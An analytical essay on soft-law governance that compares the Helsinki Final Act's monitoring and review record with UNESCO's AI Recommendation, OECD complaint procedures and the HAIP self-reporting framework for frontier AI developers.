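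In *The Final Act*, the historian Michael Morgan (2018) argues that the agreement set rules for revising the status quo and did not cement it. He thinks it misleading to describe the agreement, as people often do, as a trade in which the West recognised borders and the Soviets made promises about human rights. The wording supports him, since the first principle allows states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, as the two German states did when they united in 1990. But the two sides did bargain over what to discuss, and each then stressed its own half of the bargain. At the summit, Brezhnev emphasised that no nation could dictate another's domestic affairs, while President Ford emphasised human rights.

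The closing provisions of the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* make clear that it is not a treaty by declaring it ineligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which governs treaty registration. Two other closing provisions later proved more important. One required each state to publish the text at home and make it known "as widely as possible", and the other required all the states to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

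Every decision at these meetings required consensus, so any of the 35 states could block a document, an agenda or the date of a session.

### How evidence got from Soviet citizens to foreign governments

Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act, probably because the leadership was proud of the clauses on borders. Badalassi and Snyder credit its publication with spurring independent groups across the Soviet bloc. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report on whether the government was keeping its promises. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

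The Moscow group based its reports on statements by Soviet citizens. Some travelled great distances to deliver their information, and the group called them "messengers", according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (2017). Others telephoned with news of arrests and house searches until the authorities cut off most members' lines. By 1982 the group had issued 194 documents, all addressed to the heads of state who had signed the Final Act.

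Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a founding member, recalled in The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2024) that the authorities intercepted the group's letters to the embassies. At the members' request, foreign journalists in Moscow then passed the information to newspapers and governments abroad. States had also promised in the Final Act to increase journalists' opportunities to speak to their sources, so a Soviet official who expelled a reporter for visiting Orlov would have given the group another violation to report.

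The United States soon had an office to receive this material. Two weeks after the summit, Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman, met dissidents and Jewish activists in Moscow who urged Americans to press for the Final Act's implementation. Until then, many American politicians had dismissed the agreement as a minor part of détente, the relaxation of tension between the two blocs. In June 1976 Congress created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the US Helsinki Commission, with members from both houses and three government departments. The commission's *Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1978) traces the body's origin partly to Fenwick's conversations in Moscow.

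People in other countries also used the Final Act to make demands of their governments. The commission cites reports that 100,000 East Germans applied in 1976 to join relatives in West Germany under the provisions on family reunification. In Czechoslovakia, more than 900 people signed Charter 77, a declaration of January 1977 calling on the government to respect the rights it had accepted. Polish intellectuals formed a committee to defend workers whom the police had mistreated after strikes, and presented the workers' cause as an issue under the Final Act. In the United States, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, used American participation in the conference to press its own government.

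The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the Moscow group seriously. In reports to the Politburo, published in the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), it accused the group of casting doubt on Soviet sincerity and undermining the claim that the government was carrying out the Final Act. The KGB had reason to exaggerate the threats it dealt with, but its reports are still better evidence than the dissidents' accounts that the criticism was unwelcome to Soviet leaders.

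### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

Delegates spent eight weeks in the summer of 1977 arguing over how the Belgrade meeting would work. The Soviets wanted to discuss future proposals, while Western governments wanted to review each state's record. The West got its review, along with a rule that the meeting could not end until everyone had agreed on the time and place of the next one.

The main meeting ran from October 1977 to March 1978, mostly behind closed doors. The American delegation raised the cases of six people by name, including Orlov. Soviet delegates objected that this was interference in their internal affairs, but soon attacked the West over racism and economic injustice. The US Helsinki Commission, an interested party, concluded that they had tacitly accepted human rights as a proper subject for the conference. That reading is generous, because a government can accuse its critics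 of hypocrisy without accepting their right to criticise. But after making such accusations, the Soviet government could not easily keep claiming that a country's domestic conduct was closed to discussion.

Since the Soviet Union could veto any criticism of itself, the concluding document recorded little more than that the states had exchanged views, disagreed, and would meet in Madrid in 1980. Few other governments had been willing to join the United States in criticizing the Soviet Union. Christianity Today's *Did the Belgrade Conference Make a Difference?* describes a tendency to "let Arthur do it", meaning Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation and was the only diplomat to name prisoners publicly.

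Governments made more concessions before and during the Belgrade meeting than in its final document. By the commission's figures, an average of about 1,150 Jews a month left the Soviet Union in 1976, and about 1,800 a month during the meeting. The price of an exit visa fell from 400 roubles to 200. By February 1977 Bulgaria had settled 24 cases of divided families, compared with two in all of 1974, and Czechoslovakia settled 13 of 20 American cases involving children.

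Some of these concessions were for show. Romania let more Jews leave for Israel in the autumn of 1977, as the meeting opened, but 1,470 fewer over the whole year. The concessions were also easy to make, since a government could release a family without having to tolerate an opposition. They still made a great difference to the families, and the upward trend in Soviet emigration outlasted the meeting. Hansard (1978) records a British minister telling Parliament that more than 9,000 Jews had reportedly left in the first five months of that year.

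The Madrid meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Poland's government imposed martial law during the talks. Soviet negotiators fought so hard to shorten the review that delegates did not settle the procedure until four days after the main meeting opened. To get a review at all, the West had to accept a slightly shorter one and drop the provision that another meeting would follow automatically.

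This time the Americans named 119 people, and a wider range of allied and neutral governments joined in the criticism, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983). The commission points out that delegates needed consensus to adopt a document but not to criticise. A foreign minister could therefore mention Orlov in a speech even if a Soviet veto kept his name out of the conclusions.

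The Soviet side also wanted the Madrid meeting to agree to a conference on military security in Europe. Western governments refused without progress on human rights. In July 1983 Moscow suddenly dropped its opposition to a meeting of experts on contacts between people, and 34 states accepted a concluding document. Malta alone held out for a meeting on Mediterranean security. It gave way in September, apparently because the others had decided to go ahead without it.

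The third review ran in Vienna from November 1986 to January 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev now led the Soviet Union, and governments allowed campaign groups to attend the official discussions, where the people who collected complaints could meet the diplomats who used them.

### The rules on military exercises

The Final Act also contained promises about troops, because each side feared that the other might disguise an attack as an exercise. States were to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops. Anyone who knew the dates and the rough number of troops could tell whether a state had complied, whereas a promise to "respect human rights" is harder to check. The text describes the measure as voluntary, similar to the wording Russia won in the AI Recommendation.

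States gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, according to an article by the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter for the OSCE, the conference's successor. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, or 65 per cent, under tight restrictions. The Final Act also encouraged states to give notice of smaller exercises but left this optional. States did so for 53, and observers attended 19 of those.

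These figures do not give a rate of compliance, because they leave out any exercises that states should have announced but did not. Richter judges that states applied the measures in a limited and selective way. Still, a government that hid a large exercise risked discovery by satellite, and it had a reason to keep the system going because it wanted to know about the other side's exercises. There was no similar exchange over human rights, since releasing a prisoner in Kyiv did not benefit the Soviet army.

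In 1986 a conference in Stockholm, which the Madrid meeting had set up, adopted much stricter rules.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size requiring notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Host must invite every state from 17,000 troops |
| Area covered in the Soviet Union | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
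| Advance calendar | None | Yearly, with two years' warning of exercises above 75,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | At another state's request, with no right of refusal, up to three a year |

According to the U.S. State Department's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), negotiators argued for more than two years and reached a breakthrough only when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own territory in late summer 1986. The states again adopted the text by consensus, as a political commitment rather than a treaty. Soft law can therefore include inspections if the governments involved want them. But agreeing to these inspections took 11 years from the Final Act and a new Soviet leader, and both sides benefited from the result.

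### What happened to the monitors

Before Orlov founded his group, the Soviet leadership had already decided to keep jailing dissidents. In December 1975 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the country held 860 political prisoners and that arrests would have to continue despite foreign attention. By May 1978 the authorities had confined 17 of the 55 members of the Helsinki groups. That year a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and then five years of internal exile.

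The Moscow group closed in September 1982. Its last statement, published as *MHG 195, Sept '82* (1982) in the underground journal A Chronicle of Current Events, lists 16 people from the group and its allies who were in prison or exile. Only three members were still free, and one of them, the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova, faced a criminal charge based mainly on the group's own documents.

Being named abroad did little to help most activists. The US Helsinki Commission, which had every reason to claim success, admitted that American speeches at the Madrid meeting had hardly eased most activists' plight. It estimated that the Soviet authorities had imprisoned more than 500 people for Helsinki-related activity during the meeting. NATO's *Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1982) found no improvement in the Soviet bloc over the six months to October 1982, and significant deterioration in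 some cases. In 1985 the CIA judged that the KGB had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Still, the activists asked foreign governments to keep raising their cases, so they evidently thought the publicity was worth having.

Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union shows the limits of the Final Act's text most clearly. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973, two years before the Act was signed. The number fell to about 14,000 in 1976, rose to about 51,000 in 1979, then fell to under 3,000 in 1982 and under 1,000 in 1984. The Act's wording on family reunification did not change between 1976 and 1984, so it cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

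The prospect of trade and arms control agreements with the United States explains Soviet emigration policy better than the Final Act does. An American law of 1974 had made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration. In the late 1970s Soviet leaders wanted those terms, and they also wanted the Senate to approve a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter restricted grain sales and asked the Senate to set the treaty aside. Soviet leaders then had much less to lose by cutting emigration. The Final Act gave Western negotiators an agreed standard to cite, but most of the pressure came from trade and arms control.

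Orlov's release fits the same explanation. The Soviet government sent him to the United States in 1986 as part of a deal to settle a spy scandal before a summit. The Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled his conviction only in 1990, after the country's politics had changed. It found that he had criticised officials for not complying with international agreements on human rights, and that this was not a crime.

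### Whether Helsinki helped to end communist rule

In *The Helsinki Effect*, the political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) makes the boldest claim for the Final Act. He argues that its human rights norms contributed directly to the fall of communism by changing the agenda of East–West relations and giving opposition movements a common platform. People who disagreed about religion, nationalism or economics could all demand that their government keep the commitments it had signed.

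Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* gives more weight to the people who used the text. It describes a network of activists in both blocs who made human rights a central subject of diplomacy and influenced governments on each side. This account is easier to defend because each step left a record, from the Moscow group's documents to Goldberg's speeches. It also implies that the text would have achieved little without the network.

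Morgan's publisher calls the Final Act a blueprint for ending the Cold War. Francis Sempa, reviewing *The Final Act*, replies that authors tend to inflate the importance of subjects they have spent years on. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a mistake in Morgan's account, and rival explanations of the Cold War's end challenge that account more seriously.

Soviet economic growth had slowed badly by the early 1980s, and the price of oil, a main source of foreign currency, roughly halved in 1986. Poland and Hungary owed large sums to Western lenders. These governments would have needed reform, or at least foreign goodwill, even if they hadn't signed the Final Act in 1975. American military spending added to the strain. But economic trouble and military pressure don't explain why the change was mostly peaceful, because a government short of money can still order troops to fire on protesters.

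Gorbachev's choices explain the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe better than the Final Act does. He released political prisoners, and in 1989 he declined to use Soviet troops to save the region's governments. When he took office in 1985, the monitors' groups were broken and emigration was close to its lowest point in years. If the Final Act had been strong enough to undermine the system by itself, there should have been more sign of it by then.

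Thomas's defenders can answer that the Final Act affected Gorbachev's choices, and there is some evidence for this. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary of his astonishment at the numbers in Andropov's 1975 report and at the state's long deception about them. Andropov had prepared the report partly because of foreign criticism, so pressure from abroad did lead to an honest count inside the government. However, Chernyaev was reacting to the figures, and he might have become a reformer without the Final Act.

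Comparing signatories with countries that did not sign doesn't settle the matter either. Communist rule also ended in two non-signatories, Albania and Mongolia, in the early 1990s, which suggests that the Final Act was not necessary for it to end. But it ended there after changes in countries that had signed, so the Final Act may have contributed indirectly.

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) helps explain why the effect was so uneven. Simmons argued that treaties matter mostly through domestic politics. A ratified treaty can put an issue on a government's agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise by making success seem more likely. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor harsh dictatorships. People in stable democracies have less to gain from a treaty, and people in harsh dictatorships cannot safely use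 it.

The Soviet Union of 1980 was too repressive for this to work. Poland, with a strong church and strikes that the government could not always suppress, was more promising. After 1986 the Soviet Union moved into the middle group, and the Moscow group resumed its work in 1989. Simmons studied binding treaties. A text that nobody can invoke in court lacks one of her three channels, so it depends more on the other two.

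The Helsinki Final Act probably contributed to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, but less than economic decline or Gorbachev's decisions did. It had more influence on who was ready to lead when communist rule weakened, and on what they asked for. Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, became president of Czechoslovakia in December 1989.

### What made the text useful, and what the AI Recommendation has

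Five conditions helped people to use the Final Act, and the AI Recommendation meets none of them fully.

The states met to review one another's conduct, and everyone knew the date of the first meeting two years in advance. Governments made concessions as it approached, and monitors knew when their evidence would be most useful. Later meetings were not guaranteed, because delegates had to bargain for each one. Under the AI Recommendation, governments have to report periodically, but no meeting requires them to answer other governments' questions about their reports. A delegate could still stand up at UNESCO's General Conference and name a country that uses AI for mass surveillance, because a speech there, as at Madrid, needs nobody's consent.

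Some Helsinki promises were specific. Under the provisions on family reunification, governments were to charge fees only for successful applications and reconsider rejected ones at reasonably short intervals, so a family could tell whether officials had complied. UNESCO's text has a few comparable clauses, mainly those on social scoring and mass surveillance. The closest equivalent for frontier developers is the rule on testing before release, which contains no number or deadline. The text is therefore specific enough to check compliance in some government uses of AI, but barely so in the development of frontier models.

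The monitors also had information. A prisoner's wife knew that the police had taken him, and she could tell Orlov. Outsiders can find some faults in an AI model once a company has released it, but they cannot see what the company's staff found beforehand or which warnings its managers overruled, unless an employee takes the risk of telling them. The AI Recommendation calls for transparency but gives outsiders no access to a company's test results, so people trying to monitor frontier AI mostly lack the information they need.

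The Helsinki Final Act also had a sponsor in the United States. Congress gave it a permanent staff, and the State Department raised it in negotiations on other subjects. No government does this for UNESCO's AI Recommendation. The United States is about to leave UNESCO. The European Union has the market power to be a sponsor, but it also has a binding AI Act and more reason to use its influence to enforce that. China would find it awkward to champion a text with a clause against mass surveillance.

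Finally, the Soviet Union wanted things that its critics could withhold, including trade, a nuclear arms treaty and a conference on military security. Frontier AI developers also want things from governments, such as public contracts, electricity for data centres and permission to sell abroad. No government is known to have made any of these conditional on following UNESCO's text. A finance ministry acting alone could set that condition for its own purchases.

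Even if all five conditions were met, the Helsinki record would still be about states. A Soviet official could let a family emigrate by signing a document, whereas British officials can't change a Google DeepMind model that way.

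## Complaints against companies under the OECD Guidelines

Like UNESCO's texts, the OECD Guidelines are non-binding, but governments address them to companies, so a frontier developer can't dismiss them as promises made by others. Anyone who thinks a company has ignored them can complain to a National Contact Point, even if the company never endorsed them.

Governments created the contact points in 1984 and added the complaints procedure in 2000, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Contact points now exist in 52 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Each can hear complaints about companies that operate in or from its country, so OpenAI and Anthropic could face complaints in Washington, and Google DeepMind in London. China does not take part, but the French contact point has handled a complaint against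 Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer, because Shein sells in France. It could hear a complaint about a Chinese AI developer's services in France on the same basis.

### How a complaint proceeds

Interested people and organisations from any country can file a complaint for free. The complainant says what the company did and which parts of the Guidelines it failed to follow. OECD Watch (2024), an international network of campaign groups, advises people to make the complaint part of a broader strategy, because the company's participation is voluntary.

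If a case involves several countries, their contact points agree on which will lead. The lead is usually the contact point in the country where the company has its headquarters. This was so in about two-thirds of the 15 cases closed in 2025 in which the headquarters and the alleged harm were in different participating countries.

The contact point then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. Among cases closed in 2025, contact points had accepted 86 per cent of those from campaign groups but only 39 per cent of those from individuals, who often misunderstand what the procedure covers.

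After accepting a case, the contact point offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. Either side can refuse. The terms of any agreement often stay confidential. If the two sides don't reach one, the contact point publishes a final statement, normally with recommendations to the company. Some contact points also make a finding on whether the company breached the Guidelines, but only seven of the 52 did so in cases closed between 2023 and 2025. The American contact point has traditionally declined to make such findings.

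Contact points are supposed to check later whether the company has kept the agreement or followed the recommendations. They cannot fine it or order it to pay compensation. A government can add its own penalty. In 2014 Canada announced that mining and energy companies that refused to take part in the process would lose government support abroad. The next year its contact point warned China Gold International Resources that the company's failure to respond to a complaint about a mine in Tibet would count against any request for trade promotion or export finance.

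Losing export finance can hurt a mining company that relies on it, but it would have little effect on a frontier developer that raises billions of dollars from private investors. Such a developer might care about losing government contracts, though.

### How often complaints succeed

OECD Watch's *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015) reviewed the first 15 years of complaints and found that 35 of 250 complaints from communities and campaign groups (14 per cent) had led to some remedy, meaning something that repairs or makes up for the harm. Results were similar in 2018, when contact points concluded 34 cases. Eleven reached mediation, and four of those produced an agreement, which is 36 per cent of the mediated cases but 12 per cent of all concluded cases. OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted two cases from campaign groups that had led to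 remedy.

The OECD's own figures for the last two years are more detailed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 56 | 120 |
| Cases closed | 52 | 56 |
| Closed cases that contact points had accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Accepted cases known to have gone to mediation | 7 | 12 |
| Agreements after mediation | 4 | 3 |
| All agreements | 7 | 7 |
| Findings of a breach, at least in part | 5 | 7 |

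In both years, seven of the 30 accepted cases (23 per cent) ended in agreement. Not all of these agreements came from mediation, and in two of the 2024 cases the parties settled outside the process. Individuals filed 71 per cent of the record number of complaints in 2025, so the record may not lead to many more agreements.

OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* reports three agreements that year, plus one outside the formal process, while the OECD reports seven. The totals differ partly because the OECD includes complaints from trade unions and individuals, whereas OECD Watch covers those from communities and campaign groups.

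The OECD and OECD Watch also use different standards. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* gives a headline success rate of 57 per cent for 2024, based on four agreements in seven mediated cases. This rate excludes cases in which the company refused to negotiate. The OECD also counts recommendations and findings as useful outcomes, whereas OECD Watch focuses on whether the people harmed received anything.

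In 2024, the Swiss contact point mediated an agreement between a union and Lombard Odier, a banking group. The union had complained that the bank invested in a hotel operator that allegedly dismissed union members and had strikers imprisoned. The bank agreed to a joint commitment on human rights and to join other investors in pressing the operator to follow the Guidelines. The OECD could reasonably count the agreement as a success, but the agreement by itself did not get any of the dismissed workers their jobs back.

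Nobody knows how often companies follow recommendations. Contact points planned to follow up on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported on recommendations in only six cases. Companies had carried out all the recommendations in two of the six and none in another two. In the remaining two, the contact points reported what each side said without reaching a conclusion. Even full compliance might not result from the complaint, because a company can accept recommendations that match what it already planned to do.

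### The complaint about Gamma's spyware

In February 2013 the campaign group Privacy International and four other organisations complained to the UK contact point about Gamma International UK, which exported surveillance software called FinFisher. They alleged that Gamma had supplied it to Bahrain, where the authorities used such products in the arrest, detention and torture of political opponents.

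The UK National Contact Point accepted the complaint but said that this did not mean it considered Gamma in breach. It invited both sides to mediation and, when they did not settle, examined the case itself. It could not verify whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain. Gamma's lawyer "raised obstacles" to the investigation, according to Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation*, and the contact point regarded this as a lack of good faith.

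The contact point still found in December 2014 that Gamma had breached the Guidelines, partly because the company had no human rights policy and had not done proper due diligence (looking for harms it might cause and acting to prevent them). To find this, the contact point did not need to prove that any software had reached Bahrain. That is encouraging for anyone considering a complaint about AI, because outsiders can show that a company lacks a policy more easily than they can discover what happened in secret.

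The UK National Contact Point recommended that Gamma take account of international evidence about its customers, join industry schemes on good practice, communicate more openly, and cooperate with official efforts to help victims of misuse. It asked for an update in November 2015 and got no reply. Its *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)". Gamma International UK had stopped actively trading in 2013, so it may have had little business left to reform, but the wider Gamma group also refused to give Privacy International or the BBC a copy of any human rights policy.

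Better evidence about Bahrain came from a leak. In August 2014, after the contact point had drafted its statement, Bahrain Watch reported on documents that appeared to show Gamma communicating with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The contact point, which relied on Gamma's cooperation, had not obtained these documents in 18 months.

The result also depended on the country. On the same day in 2013, Privacy International and its partners filed a complaint in Germany against Trovicor, which sold internet monitoring products. The German contact point rejected most of it that December and agreed to examine only the company's general risk management, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK rebukes German-British software company Gamma*. The evidence in the two cases may have differed, but complainants can't count on contact points to apply the same standard.

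### Complaints about AI

There appears to be no public complaint about a frontier model or the companies that supply data and computing for one. Contact points may have received some that they rejected or have not yet assessed. In 2025 the OECD recorded 13 complaints about information and communication companies, nearly double that sector's usual share, but the category includes social media and other technology companies as well as AI.

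*Advocacy to OECD to slow down AGI developers*, a call for volunteers connected with the campaign group PauseAI, proposes complaints against companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The organisers hoped that the OECD would put their questions to the companies and that the answers would provide material for lawsuits and the press. This is too optimistic, because national contact points, not the OECD, handle the complaints, and a company can decline to answer, as Gamma did.

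The closest completed case concerns Uber's use of algorithms to manage drivers. An international alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch contact point in April 2021. The two sides could not agree on mediation terms, so the contact point examined the case and published its findings in May 2025. It found that Uber had not done enough to check whether drivers earned a living wage or to consult them about decisions that affected them. It also found Uber's practices for blocking drivers from the app inadequate on transparency, non-discrimination and the handling of grievances, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the drivers' allegations of racial bias.

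This shows that a contact point can handle a complaint about software, at least when the people affected know what happened to them. But the Dutch case took four years, and the contact point could only recommend changes and plan to check on them a year later.

### What the OECD expects of AI developers

Governments gave complainants firmer grounds for cases about technology when they revised the Guidelines in 2023. Under the revised text, companies should carry out due diligence on harms connected with technological innovation. Those that develop new technology, or new uses for existing tools, should anticipate harmful effects while promoting responsible innovation.

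The OECD took three more years to explain in detail how this applies to AI. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, dates the guidance to 19 February 2026. The OECD (2026) sets out six steps for companies: adopt policies, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, report publicly, and help remedy the harms. The guidance covers suppliers and users of AI as well as developers, and contact points can use it when deciding complaints.

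Some of its suggestions concern decisions that UNESCO's text hardly addresses. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. It should consider dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company. Before deployment, it could write a response plan stating what would trigger a correction, who would decide, and whether the plan is binding. It could then release the model gradually as evidence about the risks comes in.

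In its most demanding passage, the OECD says that where significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, it is "important to cease development and deployment" until the developer can manage the risks sufficiently. A company should test a suspended model extensively before bringing it back, and in extreme cases may have to retire it permanently.

The OECD also expects developers to weigh both the severity and the likelihood of a harm. If a model poses a small risk of catastrophe and a large risk of minor harm, the company should be able to show that it is monitoring both. A company cannot always blame its customers for misuse. In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells software for monitoring workers to a buyer with a record of unlawful union-busting. The OECD considers the seller to have contributed to the resulting harm, because the product's intended use was likely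 to cause it and the seller had not built in enough safeguards.

However, most of the specific suggestions are "practical examples", which the OECD says are not a checklist and will not suit every situation. They set no threshold at which a developer must train a smaller model, so a company could reply to a complaint that it had considered one and decided against it. Even under the passage on stopping development, the company judges whether significant harm is imminent.

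In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch says it is disappointed that the OECD did not list the many ways AI can harm people and the environment, or address its misuse by repressive governments. The OECD says it avoided focusing on particular risks to keep the guidance from going out of date. That is a fair reason in a field that changes quickly, but it leaves complainants with more to prove. They can cite the guidance's example of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but for a new kind of risk they first have to argue that the guidance covers it. OECD Watch still recommends citing the guidance in complaints.

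Investors and customers can use the OECD's guidance without filing a complaint. The OECD suggests that investors raise concerns with AI companies, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell their shares. Customers can ask a developer which risks it has found and what it has done about them. But the OECD acknowledges that customers may find it difficult or impossible to stop dealing with a developer of general-purpose AI, because there are so few.

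### Mediation or binding law

The OECD argues that mediation costs the parties nothing, covers subjects from wages to pollution, and can deal with a company's conduct in countries that have not signed up to the Guidelines. A settlement can also include compensation or better due diligence, which a critical final statement cannot guarantee. By the OECD's count, only 19 per cent of cases in which the parties took part in good faith ended without agreement in 2024.

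That last figure is weak evidence about the companies that most need outside pressure. Refusal to take part is becoming less common, and accounted for 39 per cent of the cases that ended without agreement in 2025, down from 64 per cent in 2023. But mediation has led to agreement less often, in eight of 11 cases in 2023, four of seven in 2024 and three of 12 in 2025. The numbers are small, but one plausible explanation is that contact points used to mediate mainly with companies that were already willing to settle, and more reluctant companies now take part too.

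OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) credits many complaints with contributing to remedy or changing business practices, but it calls for binding regulation, arguing that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly. OECD Watch also blames governments for giving most contact points too few staff and too little money. The OECD's figures support this criticism, since 41 per cent of contact points had the equivalent of one full-time employee or fewer in 2024.

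Gamma's silence is good evidence for OECD Watch's view, but a case against Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, better supports the OECD's. Three campaign groups complained in 2019 that Bonsucro had not dealt properly with alleged abuses by a member company in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in 2022 the UK contact point found that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines by readmitting the company without adequate checks. The contact point later approached the parties for a follow-up, and they resumed talks in January 2025 and then reached an agreement. The finding may have helped, although the settlement took six years.

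Bonsucro depends on its reputation for responsible sourcing, so it had reason to care about the finding. Companies without such a reason are unlikely to respond unless a law or contract requires them to. Kenya's High Court could order Worldcoin to delete its biometric data, whereas a contact point could only have recommended it. Mediation would still be useful under binding law, since a company that might otherwise lose in court has more reason to settle.

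### What a complaint could do about training or release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three months, and a former employee says the company's tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A contact point could not order the company to wait. Accepted cases that ended in 2025 lasted 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14. The company would therefore probably have replaced the model several times before the contact point issued a final statement.

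The complainants would also struggle to prove their case. The company could refuse to hand over its test results, and the OECD recognises commercial confidentiality as a legitimate limit on disclosure. Even with the results, a contact point with one employee might not be able to interpret them. If the developer were American, the American contact point would probably lead, and it might not make a finding. Complainants could try the British or French contact point instead if the model had caused harm in Britain or France.

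A complaint about a developer's policies is more likely to succeed than one about a particular model. Contact points already tend to seek changes in a company's due diligence at its headquarters, and such changes could apply to every later model. Complainants could ask whether the developer has a response plan, who has authority to stop a training run, and whether it consulted anyone outside the company about the risks. If it had no plan, the contact point could find a breach without seeing any test results, much as the British contact point did with Gamma.

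The contact point could then recommend, for example, that the developer give a safety officer the power to delay a release and publish the reasons whenever managers overrule that officer. The company could ignore the recommendation, but an investor could put the same proposal to a shareholder vote, and a ministry could write it into a contract. A government could go further and refuse to buy from any AI developer that ignores its contact point. Canada similarly threatened to withhold export support from mining companies.

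## When companies report on themselves

A National Contact Point looks at a company only after somebody complains, and the complainant has to find most of the evidence. Two newer systems rely on what companies disclose about themselves. The OECD runs one for the G7, in which AI developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation run the other, which collects what thousands of companies have published about AI. Neither system needs a national law, so both can cover companies whose governments have done nothing about AI.

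### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and produced its voluntary code of conduct later that year. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies to describe how they carry out these actions.

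The first version of the HAIP reporting framework has 39 questions, on subjects from risk and security to safety research (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Companies are asked, for example, how they classify risks, how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, and whether they use outside experts. They are also asked whether they publish test results, but not what the results were or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

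The OECD publishes the companies' answers in full but does not review or verify them, leaving each company responsible for accuracy. A company that lied might break ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors, but it faces no penalty for a vague answer.

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 in the first round and 35 in the second. Few of these organisations train frontier models, and the others include a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Ten of the 19 newcomers in the second round are French, probably because the OECD launched the second version in Paris during France's G7 presidency.

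| Developer | First round | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Reported |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Reported |
| Google | 28 pages | Probably reported |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report yet |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report yet |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | No report | No report |

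Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) gives the page counts. The OECD (2026) listed the pledges in May, naming more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new version. Companies can report at any time, so Amazon and Mistral may still do so. Meta's absence is more significant because the company helped design the questionnaire. Chinese developers could not report in the first round, which was open only to companies based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD AI Principles. China met none of these conditions.

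### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about outside testing

One question is whether and how a company uses independent experts to find and assess risks. A regulator could learn from a good answer, for example, who tested the model, how long the testers had, and whether the company had to act on their findings.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most of the questionnaire by referring readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website. One answer, for example, points to the hub's section on internal and external risk assessments. In the opening section, on identifying risks, Anthropic answered "yes" to a question about incident reports and referred readers to the hub for the other seven questions. It gave a few direct answers later, for instance that all new staff learn about its safety framework when they join.

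OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a much fuller answer. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. It had also worked with the American and British government safety institutes and with two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. But OpenAI had already described this work in documents published with its models, which the answer links to. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nine months before the OECD opened the framework, so the framework cannot have caused that testing.

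OpenAI's answer on risk thresholds may contain a little more new information, but most of it restates the company's safety framework. Under that framework, a model that scores "High" on capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before further development. OpenAI added that it classifies risks across the whole business as acceptable, in need of reduction, or unacceptable. It did not say where the lines between these categories fall, so an outsider can't use the answer to check a decision.

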